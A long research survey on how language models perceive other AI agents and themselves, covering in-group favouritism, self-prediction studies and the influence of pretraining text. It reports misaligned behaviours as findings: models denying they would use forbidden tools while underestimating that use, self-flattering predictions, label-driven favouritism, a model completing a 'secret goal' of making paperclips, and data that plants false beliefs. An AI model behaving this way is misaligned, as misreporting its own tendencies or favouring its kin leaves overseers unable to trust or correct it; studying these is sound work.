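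Cassel and colleagues define welfare regard as a tendency to consider whether an action will help or hurt others for their own sake, rather than because they are useful. Averaged across the environments, Opus 4.8 acted consistently with this definition 38% of the time, and the other models did so 27% to 32% of the time.

Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own family, while Grok showed less regard for other Grok models. The average difference between how a model treated its own family and other families was as large as 13 percentage points.

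In the buying environment, the experimenters varied the other agent's name and behaviour separately to see which mattered. Claude gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Only changing the name had a clear effect, even though the two models behaved differently.

A belief that Claude models are more capable does not seem to explain this, because Claude rated the abilities of both kinds of agent at about 75 out of 100. It usually did not mention the other agent's identity. It typically said that it was maximising efficiency when it helped an agent labelled as Claude, and that it needed to focus on its own task when it refused an agent with another label.

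Claude also voiced more concern about larger models when Cassel and colleagues asked it to build experiments on 66 open-weight models. They gave Claude no information about size beyond what appeared in names such as Qwen3-32B. The rank correlation between size and concern was 0.86, where 1 would mean that concern rose in exactly the same order as size. Neither the models' scores on a knowledge test nor Claude's estimates of those scores improved the prediction of concern. In one case, Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". Claude could make this judgement about whether the model matters morally without ascribing any preference or reasoning style to it.

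Expressed distress had a more direct effect. In one version of the peer environment, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and helping a peer, who sent one of five scripted messages. Claude kept working when the message showed no distress or a moderate amount, but nearly always helped when the distress was high or extreme. Here Claude was responding to what the peer wrote as well as to who the peer was.

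Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent regard. A model might comfort a distressed agent without caring about that agent's welfare. It might be following human norms, trying to be helpful as it generally does, or avoiding anything that resembles distress.

### Changing who the model thinks it is

To favour its own family, a model has to identify which family that is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) altered this identification by giving models false identities. They asked a model to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

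On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names on 87% to 98% of the items. But GPT-4o favoured GPT on only 51% to 53% of items, about chance, when the researchers accessed it through OpenAI's developer interface with no system prompt stating its identity.

A single line in the system prompt could restore or reverse the preference. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini on 94% of items when the line identified it as ChatGPT, and on 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. The preference also affected practical judgements. In one test, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. With the Gemini identity, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12. These differences are small, but the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests of this kind.

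The word-association effect appeared even when the name belonged to Kingo, a model Lehr and colleagues had invented. No model could have learned anything about Kingo's character, so the preference must have come from the instruction that Kingo was "you". Favouritism towards a copy therefore may not reflect a belief that the copy has good qualities. Lehr and colleagues say their results do not show that models are sentient or have a human sense of self.

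### Three copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same model each had to convert one program into a different programming language. They couldn't all succeed. None of them knew about the others at first, and they had to work out one another's motives for themselves. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several Claude models.

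All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were impeding them on purpose. The conflict was real, but it started because the agents had incompatible instructions, not because any of them meant to obstruct the others. The three agents had the same weights, so an instance could have found the right explanation by asking what it would do if its own instructions named a different language.

That would have been a good way to predict the others, because copies in similar situations often act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

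In episodes that ended in a truce, agents often stopped seeing the others as hostile and came to see them as following conflicting directives. Episodes with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, but most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not. After one conflict, an instance of Opus 4.8 wrote "My peers have behaved with integrity" and said that it had behaved badly itself. Those peers were two copies of the same model, and it judged them morally better than itself based on what each had done in that episode.

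The experiment shows that models readily ascribe motives to their copies, but this doesn't mean they ascribe a lasting character to them. An agent can think that another is trying to stop it without expecting it to be hostile later. Anthropic counted how the episodes ended but not how often the agents ascribed each motive, so a better understanding of the other agents may have led to the truces or resulted from them.

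### Acting on a label without ascribing a character

A model can respond to a label without believing anything about the other agent's character. A program that printed 20 whenever a prompt contained "humans" and 0 whenever it contained "AI" would match the typical guesses of Kim's 21 models. Language models are far more complicated, but we can't tell from their guesses alone whether they picture their opponents in any detail.

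A model may also need to know only whether the other agent will make the same choice as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other player earned 0.

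Suppose both players plan to defect, but one thinks that if it switches to cooperating, the other will switch too with probability b. Switching then earns it 2b points on average, compared with 1 for defecting, so it should switch if b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, but it doesn't require the player to think the other is kind, cautious or trustworthy.

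Six of the nine models behaved roughly in line with this calculation. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues also used another model to classify the models' stated reasons. Maximising one's own score was important throughout, while concern for the players' combined score was mostly absent.

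Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models in a larger study, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other agent's choices would match their own. The selfish models that gave more to a supposed copy in Long and Teplica's first study may also have done so because they expected its choices to match theirs.

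Some models respond to a similarity score even when it is uninformative. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored it but sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues warn that such a score "may function merely as a persuasive label".

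The fifth model, GPT-5.4 mini, always defected, even when the prompt said that the other agent's decision-making was 100% similar to its own. Its reasoning tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect. It could therefore have believed that the other agent was like itself and still seen no reason to cooperate, so a model whose behavior doesn't change with a label may still believe the label.

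## Are the descriptions accurate?

A model can act on a completely wrong idea of another agent. Checking such an idea starts with finding out how the agents actually differ, for example whether one is more cautious than the other.

### How much models differ

Different models have measurably different characters. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compares Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 across 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, such as whether to take a new job. For each conversation, a Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as warmth or accuracy, the replies expressed. The researchers combined values that tended to appear together into four scales, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

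On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 scored 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.14 towards deference. This 0.38 gap is small compared with the variation between conversations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 only about 61% of the time. An observer using only this scale would need about 75 conversations with an unidentified model to tell which of the two it was with 95% accuracy. Opus 4.7 is more cautious on average, but an agent that had interacted with each model once would have little reason to say so.

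The news site The Decoder points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, and that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models studied, so any tendency to read its own replies as warm would have exaggerated the differences. But the results agree with users' earlier comments that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and with Anthropic's description of Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. Observers with enough experience of two models can apparently describe them correctly.

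*AI Model Evaluations*, a list of tests from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, includes a personality benchmark with 30 judged traits and 21 measured characteristics of how a model communicates. Personality questionnaires are a less reliable basis for comparison. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) found that models' scores were unstable across model sizes, even on questionnaires adapted for language models.

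Responses from the same weights can also express different values in different contexts. Anthropic found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could therefore form different impressions of the plan and of Claude.

A new persona can reverse a model's preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B chose under different personas. An evil persona's preferences correlated negatively with the default assistant's, so it tended to pick what the assistant avoided. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a model's choices from its internal activity, on the assistant alone. The probe still helped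 to predict the evil persona's choices, which suggests that the personas' preferences come partly from the same internal processes. But a description that is accurate for Gemma as an assistant could be the opposite of the truth for another instance of Gemma with a different system prompt.

### Recognising a model from its writing

An agent that does not know which model it is dealing with may have only that model's text to judge by. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models can learn from such text, using nine models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. One model responded to a task. Another, the identifier, read the response and chose which family the writer belonged to, or answered that it could not tell. The prompt told the identifier to look at reasoning patterns in maths and code, linguistic style in summaries and dialogue,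 or values in answers to moral and political questions.

Choi and colleagues scored the identifiers with a measure called F1, which combines recall and precision. An identifier's recall for GPT is the share of GPT texts that it labels "GPT". Its precision is the share of texts it labels "GPT" that GPT models really wrote. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so the score is high only when both are high.

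Identifiers were best at recognising texts from their own families. GPT models scored 0.37 on maths solutions by GPT models, well above their scores for other families. Many identifiers also labelled over 90% of their own family's texts correctly. Choi and colleagues conclude that models can reliably identify members of their own family.

However, a model can get high accuracy on its own family by guessing that family too often. A program that labelled every text "GPT" would be right about all the GPT texts. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so if each model contributed equally, the program's precision would be 2/9 and its F1 would be 0.36, barely below the GPT models' 0.37.

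Choi and colleagues ran a further check with four GPT and Claude identifiers, whose scores for other families also suggest that they overused their own label. The GPT identifiers scored 0.34 for GPT and at most 0.02 for any other family, so they almost never recognised another family. "GPT" was the first option on the list, but shuffling the options barely changed the scores, so its position does not explain the result. The Claude identifiers did better, scoring 0.42 for Claude, 0.41 for GPT and 0.26 for Mistral, but close to zero for DeepSeek and Llama.

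In one case, Llama 3.3 attributed a news summary by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Llama because the language was concise and formal. That description may well have been accurate, but most assistants' summaries are concise and formal, so it may not help tell the two models apart.

Identifiers did better with models that their training data could have described. They named the right family 33.8% of the time when the other model came out before their training cutoff, and 14.9% of the time when it came out later. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time, but answering "cannot tell" also counts as wrong. The mix of models in each group may explain part of the gap between the earlier and later models. Both DeepSeek versions came out in 2025, after every identifier's known cutoff, so DeepSeek texts could lower only the score for later models.

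Exact versions were harder still to identify. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet read code by four models, it gave the exact model name between 0% and 26% of the time, and it never correctly named its close relative Claude 3.5 Haiku. Choi and colleagues report that it put Haiku in the right size category 75% of the time, but their list of models gives Haiku's size as unknown, so it is unclear what the right category was.

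Being told a model's name can make up for some of this. In another of Choi and colleagues' experiments, one model wrote an explanation to help a second model solve a maths problem. When the prompt named the second model, accuracy rose by up to 10% for weaker solvers such as Mistral 7B, and hardly changed for stronger ones such as DeepSeek R1. The explanations for weaker solvers became more structured, so the helpers probably had a roughly correct idea of which models needed more help. A prompt that only described the solver as "a weaker model" might have worked just as well.

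Choi and colleagues also had models answer questions with and without knowing which model would judge the answers. Most wrote answers that the judge liked better when they knew which model it was. But when DeepSeek knew that it would be judging its own answers, they won only 0.63 times as often as those it wrote without knowing. In this case, being the same model as the judge did not help DeepSeek predict what the judge would like.

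### Does a model know its own tendencies?

A copy should be the easiest agent for a model to describe, if the model knows its own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the largest test of whether models have this self-knowledge. It used nine evaluations and twelve models, counting three twice because they were run both with and without extra reasoning. The evaluations covered demographic bias, knowledge, giving in to pushback, exploiting a flawed scoring system, misusing tools, lying under pressure, harmful behaviour in a workplace, and two aspects of how an airline agent handles customers who demand something against policy.

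Blandfort and Pawar split each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed a particular behavior in each one. For example, the conditions in the final test of the pushback evaluation were 23 academic subjects. The model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each subject, and a user then insisted that a different option was right. The rate was the share of correct answers that the model abandoned.

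They then asked the model to predict its rate for each condition. With measured rates y and predicted rates ŷ, the score is the Pearson correlation:

r = cov(ŷ, y) / (σ(ŷ) σ(y))

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. A model that makes the same prediction for every condition also gets 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. The score doesn't depend on the overall level, so a model that predicts rates of 10%, 20% and 30% when the true rates are 40%, 50% and 60% still scores 1. Blandfort and Pawar measured errors in the overall level separately.

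A model could score well without knowing anything about itself in particular. If all assistants give in more often on obscure subjects, a model could predict its own behaviour just by knowing what assistants are like. So Blandfort and Pawar added a generic-subject control, in which they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well a model's behaviour matched the average of what other models had said about themselves. The table shows the mean correlations with the model's actual behaviour.

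| What the question included | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped a lot, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. Asking about the model itself brought no detectable improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 allows an advantage of at most about 0.03 for these questions.

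The 0.35 comes from an average of several models' answers, and averaging cancels out some of their errors, so it does not show that other models know a model better than it knows itself. It is fairer to look at one model's answers at a time. On average, these correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

### Was there anything particular to know?

A model cannot show special knowledge of itself on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour in each evaluation was specific to one model as

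1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result was about 0.04 for knowledge, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for the airline agent's policy violations.

The evaluations where there was most to know are therefore the most informative. For policy violations, the models' answers about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.11, compared with −0.09 for their answers about AI agents in general. For how often the agent passed a customer to a human, the figures were 0.22 and 0.02. These gaps are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well or better, at 0.24 and 0.21. Each evaluation also had only seven conditions in the final test, so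 differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

Models' answers about themselves showed one small sign of something more specific. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' average behaviour, these answers still had a correlation of 0.12 with what remained. They caution that a model could achieve this by reading the questions well, without any special knowledge of itself.

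Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.36 when they saw the exact questions, compared with 0.32 for the six smaller models. The larger models' predictions also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched their own. The larger models may have a better idea of how assistants behave without knowing more about themselves, perhaps because what they learned in training describes assistants in general.

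A record of a model's past behaviour was more useful to an outside analyst than to the model itself. When a model was given its own measured rates on other conditions, its predictions for the rest correlated with its actual behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.53.

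### Flattering answers

Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering but not more specific. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The gap was still 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar planned this comparison only after seeing the test results, so it is less certain than their main findings, but the gap was much larger than its margin of error.

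This bias was strongest on PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent under pressure will use a forbidden tool. Models working from a description of the situation understated how often they used the tool by 42 points on average. They answered first-person questions about any named model with denials regardless of the situation, but their answers about AI agents in general varied with the situation.

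Those denials help explain why the generic question seemed to work better overall. Models shown the exact questions scored 0.06 on PropensityBench when asked about themselves and 0.43 when asked about AI agents in general. The simple average over the other eight evaluations was 0.26 in both cases. So the models were not generally worse at describing themselves than at describing AI agents, but they sometimes failed to apply to themselves what they could predict about agents in general.

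Such a denial may be a sincere mistake or strategic misreporting, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their attempts to encourage honest answers cannot fully separate the two. Either way, a model's statement that it would never do something is weak evidence that it would not.

### The dispute over privileged access

Privileged access is information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced a test for it in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to answer questions about what it would do, such as "What would be the second character of your response?", and trained a different model on the same information about the first. If everything the first model knew about itself came from its observable behaviour, the two models should predict that behaviour about equally well.

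On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so greater ability could not explain Llama's advantage. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude, without updating what they had taught it about itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer and then picking out the second character.

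That would also explain why the advantage disappeared on some tasks. Models did no better than simple guessing at predicting the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they cannot simulate a long text in one step. Llama 70B also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user questioned it. It scored 74.5%, while GPT-4o scored 76.5% at predicting Llama.

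Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage using a different task. A model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in at most two details. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

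(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has provided 9 of the 30 points available, or 30%.

To test for privileged access, they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the family. Since predictions made without an explanation were wrong about a third of the time, this amounts to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred. Some of the advantage could come from models using their private reasoning to write the explanation, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do no private reasoning.

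Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a vehicle in a moral dilemma and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the pedestrians, it swerved. Anyone who had taken the stated principle as part of GPT-5.2's character would have predicted that it would not swerve.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no sign of privileged access. They looked for unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

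Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data the other had been trained on. With nearly 24,000 training examples in each case, a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model did.

### Why the results differ

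The studies asked models to do quite different things.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict a simple feature of one short answer | Another model trained on the same data | Large, but absent for responses to pushback |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain an answer so that others can predict similar ones | Another model's explanation of the same answer | Small |
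| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit to the prompt will change a behaviour | Another model trained on the same data | None found |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Predict how often a behaviour occurs in each condition | The same question about AI agents in general | None detected |

Self-simulation could account for much of this pattern. A model can work out one short answer internally and report a feature of it. To predict the effect of an edit, the model must compare its likely behaviour under two prompts, often over a long response. Predicting a rate requires combining many responses to many questions, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model represents such a rate. The explanation task is easier in one respect, because the model gives reasons for an answer to the current question and someone else makes the prediction.

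The model's ability may matter too. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points, which they attribute to its weaker general capabilities. Karvonen and colleagues used two small models for their comparison, so larger ones might have done better. But Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in much stronger models, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

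Karvonen and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues did find privileged access in the same two small models, on the narrower task of predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. They suggest the results may differ because the effect is fragile, or because a model needs to learn its general behaviour from a broad set of examples before any private information can help.

Training a model on its own behaviour can also make its self-descriptions out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of what they had done, and the models learned to predict the kinds of behaviour in those records. But the training changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. The improvement in prediction did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

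The evidence therefore supports the claim that models have privileged access to some simple facts about their immediate answers, but not that they have reliable privileged access to their broader tendencies, such as being cautious or honest under pressure. A claim that another instance "prefers careful proofs" describes one of these broader tendencies.

### From describing oneself to describing others

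None of these four studies asked a model to describe a copy of itself and then measured what the copy did, so we can only infer how their results apply to copies. For a copy with the same context, "What would your copy do?" has the same correct answer as "What would you do?" If a model answers the question about itself no better than a question about AI agents in general, it has no obvious way to do better when asked about its copy. Binder and colleagues tested whether their training helped models coordinate with themselves and found no clear improvement.

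It is less certain whether the flattering bias would extend to a copy. Hao and Ho found that models usually treat an exact copy as a separate agent, so they might describe a copy as frankly as they describe AI agents in general. However, Cassel and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini favoured their own model families, so those models might flatter a copy too.

Even strong privileged access would help a model describe only the traits that all its copies share. If Gemma's weights give it some insight into why Gemma answers as it does, every copy of Gemma has the same insight. A second copy might explain the first one's answers equally well, though Mayne and colleagues did not test this. But no copy could learn from the shared weights that one copy is more careful than another. In the Avalon tournament, Eve could not have learned that Bob was more conservative than Diana by examining her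 own tendencies, so she needed evidence of how the two had played.

More direct evidence about descriptions of different models suggests that an observer can judge another model fairly well when it has specific information about that model. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models from their records better than they predicted themselves. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts of other models and predicted the effects of edits about as well as models that had trained on more than 36,000 examples of their own behaviour.

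Without such evidence, a model has to rely on its training data, which may contain nothing about the other model if that model was released recently.

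## Does it come from human writing about characters and chatbots?

If the habit comes from human writing, a model that calls another instance cautious is repeating what people have written about that AI system or about characters in a similar position. The model could do this without inferring anything from the other instance's behavior.

### Why predicting words involves predicting characters

Pretraining rewards good predictions of the next word, and in a story that word often depends on what a character wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference.

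Suppose a model has to predict the word "lukewarm". References in stories are usually good, so a model that didn't take David's ambition into account might give the word a probability of 2%, while one that did might give it 20%. The training penalty for a word with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so the penalty would be 5.6 bits in the first case and 2.3 in the second. These probabilities are invented, but similar reductions over billions of passages favour weights that keep track of what each character wants.

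Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, tested what novels add to a model. They trained two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, on 2 billion words each. One version was trained only on Wikipedia, while novels made up a quarter of the other's training text. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the version trained on novels did slightly worse overall (63% correct against 65%), but it was better at predicting pronouns such as "she" and "them", and the words "know" and "want". About half of a small sample of the sentences it generated contained dialogue, while the Wikipedia version generated sentences about elections, birds' nests and ice hockey. But predicting the word "want" more accurately doesn't show that BERT could tell what a particular character wanted.

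*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It finetuned (further trained) Kimi K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which one character helps another with a spreadsheet or a personal crisis. The helpers never state a preference, but their body language implies one. When Marco asks Mai to merge two spreadsheets, her fingers are on the keyboard before she looks away from him. When Shan asks Reese for similar help, Reese's fingers stop mid-keystroke.

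The model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time after stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% after stories whose helpers seemed to dislike them, and 43% after neutral stories. The model had therefore picked up an attitude that no character stated.

The model might have done this by inferring what Mai and Reese wanted, or by associating spreadsheets with pleasant or unpleasant imagery. The results for tasks outside the stories are mixed. The model chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films 36% of the time after the neutral stories and 61% after the pro-spreadsheet ones, an increase that a simple association with spreadsheets would not obviously produce. But the rate after the anti-spreadsheet stories was 32%, barely different from the neutral rate. The experiment also measured only the model's own preferences, not how it would describe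 Mai.

### Writing about people and writing about chatbots

Novels, biographies and office documents often describe people by lasting traits, such as "dependable" in a job reference or "cautious" in a novel. The journalist Alex Reisner, cited by Roland and So, found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data for Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

Models learn from human writing which traits go together. Psychologists study these patterns by asking people to rate themselves and others on lists of adjectives, then finding which ratings rise and fall together. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) extracted the same kind of pattern from language models, using 435 adjectives. Its three main dimensions matched those from surveys with scores of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, although neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly. A model that has called a colleague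 organised can therefore predict fairly well what else people would say about that colleague.

Reviews, forum posts and published transcripts describe particular chatbots. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) collected trait words from published descriptions of several models. Descriptions of Claude used phrases such as "genuinely helpful" and "caring about the world", which the study counted as signs of kindness. Descriptions of Grok stressed reasoning, and those of Olmo stressed transparency. A model trained on these descriptions could call Claude kind even if its training data included no conversations with Claude.

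The amount of human writing about chatbots in pretraining data depends on what one counts. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) searched two large collections of pretraining text for phrases such as "the chatbot said". They appeared 138 times in the Pile, an older collection of 383 billion tokens, and 1,415 times in Dolma, a newer one of 2.6 trillion. Because Dolma is much larger, the rate rose only from 0.36 to 0.54 per billion tokens. Searching for exact phrases misses most writing about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a broad list of terms to find text about AI, including stories about hostile machines, and flagged 9.3% of its pretraining data. Much of that text probably doesn't describe any chatbot's character.

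Models learn to write about chatbots before developers train them to speak as chatbots. Šekrst sampled text from a small version of OLMo 2 that had only been pretrained, and 29% of the samples referred to an AI in the third person. Several of the prompts mentioned a chatbot or an AI system, which must have raised that figure. By contrast, the phrase "as an AI language model" was about 10,000 times as common in the example conversations used for post-training as in Dolma, a pretraining dataset.

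Stock ideas about AI can also appear in what a model writes about an AI's motives. Marks and colleagues started a private thought for Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and post-training seems unlikely to have taught Claude that goal.

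Some of the newer text comes from AI agents themselves. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) collected 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,379 agents over 23 days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The collection is public, so future models may learn how to describe agents partly from other agents.

### Names and reputations

If these descriptions come from human writing, they should depend more on a model's name and reputation than on its behaviour. Models trained on similar text should also describe each model's character similarly, and they should inaccurately describe models released after their training data ends.

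The last of these predictions fits Choi and colleagues' finding that models were worse at identifying which model wrote a text when that model was released after their own training cutoff. Agreement between models fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' descriptions of themselves mostly describe AI assistants in general.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of reputation. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for ten titles, and then each model picked the best post for each title. The posts had either no labels, correct labels naming the model that wrote them, or swapped labels.

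Claude picked its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% with the right labels and 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% with the right labels. Self-preference cannot explain that drop. All three judges favoured posts labelled as Claude's, as one would expect if they had been trained on similar text about the two companies' models.

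There were only 30 posts, and the judges assessed quality, not character. A label can also change a judgement even when it carries no reputation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story ingredients, such as events and settings, on a seven-point scale. The label said either "your own selection" or "another language model", without naming a model. Scores were about 0.4 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of who had made the selection. Lehr and colleagues' result with the invented name Kingo supports the same conclusion.

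We can conclude that a model is repeating what people have written only if its judgement matches a particular reputation, as Gemini's low opinion of Gemini seems to. It isn't enough that a model follows names more than behaviour, as Claude did in Cassel and colleagues' study when it was generous to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude.

### What happens when the text changes

Researchers can test the explanation more directly by changing a model's training data. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *Taken out of context*, finetuning GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German in the prompt.

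Repeating each description 300 times had no clear effect. With 300 different paraphrases, the model behaved as described 17% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots, up from 2% before finetuning. Even the smallest models, however, learned to recall the descriptions reliably. A model can therefore repeat what it has read about a chatbot long before it can use that information to behave like the chatbot.

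Berglund and colleagues also invented two news sources that disagreed about what each chatbot did, and other training examples showed which source was right. When one source was right 75% of the time, the model gave that source's version for 92% of the chatbots it had no examples for. However, *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that documents planted a false belief about equally well whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Models seem to learn from a source's record more than from its prestige, so a false reputation that starts in forum posts could spread quite easily if nothing else in the training data contradicts it.

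These texts described other chatbots' tasks rather than their characters, but Tice and colleagues studied something closer to character. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the writing about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it choices such as whether to make its successor loyal to its own values or to its developers' goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

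| Writing about AI in the training text | Situations like those in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover and persisted after post-training. When instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, so a model's final behavior does not simply mirror what it was trained on. Tice and colleagues did only one pretraining run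 per condition, which makes the smaller differences less certain.

These models gave the answers in the table before any post-training, so their choices were partly predictions of what an AI assistant would do. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text shapes a model's idea of AI assistants in general, but it does little to explain why a model would describe one assistant as more cautious than another.

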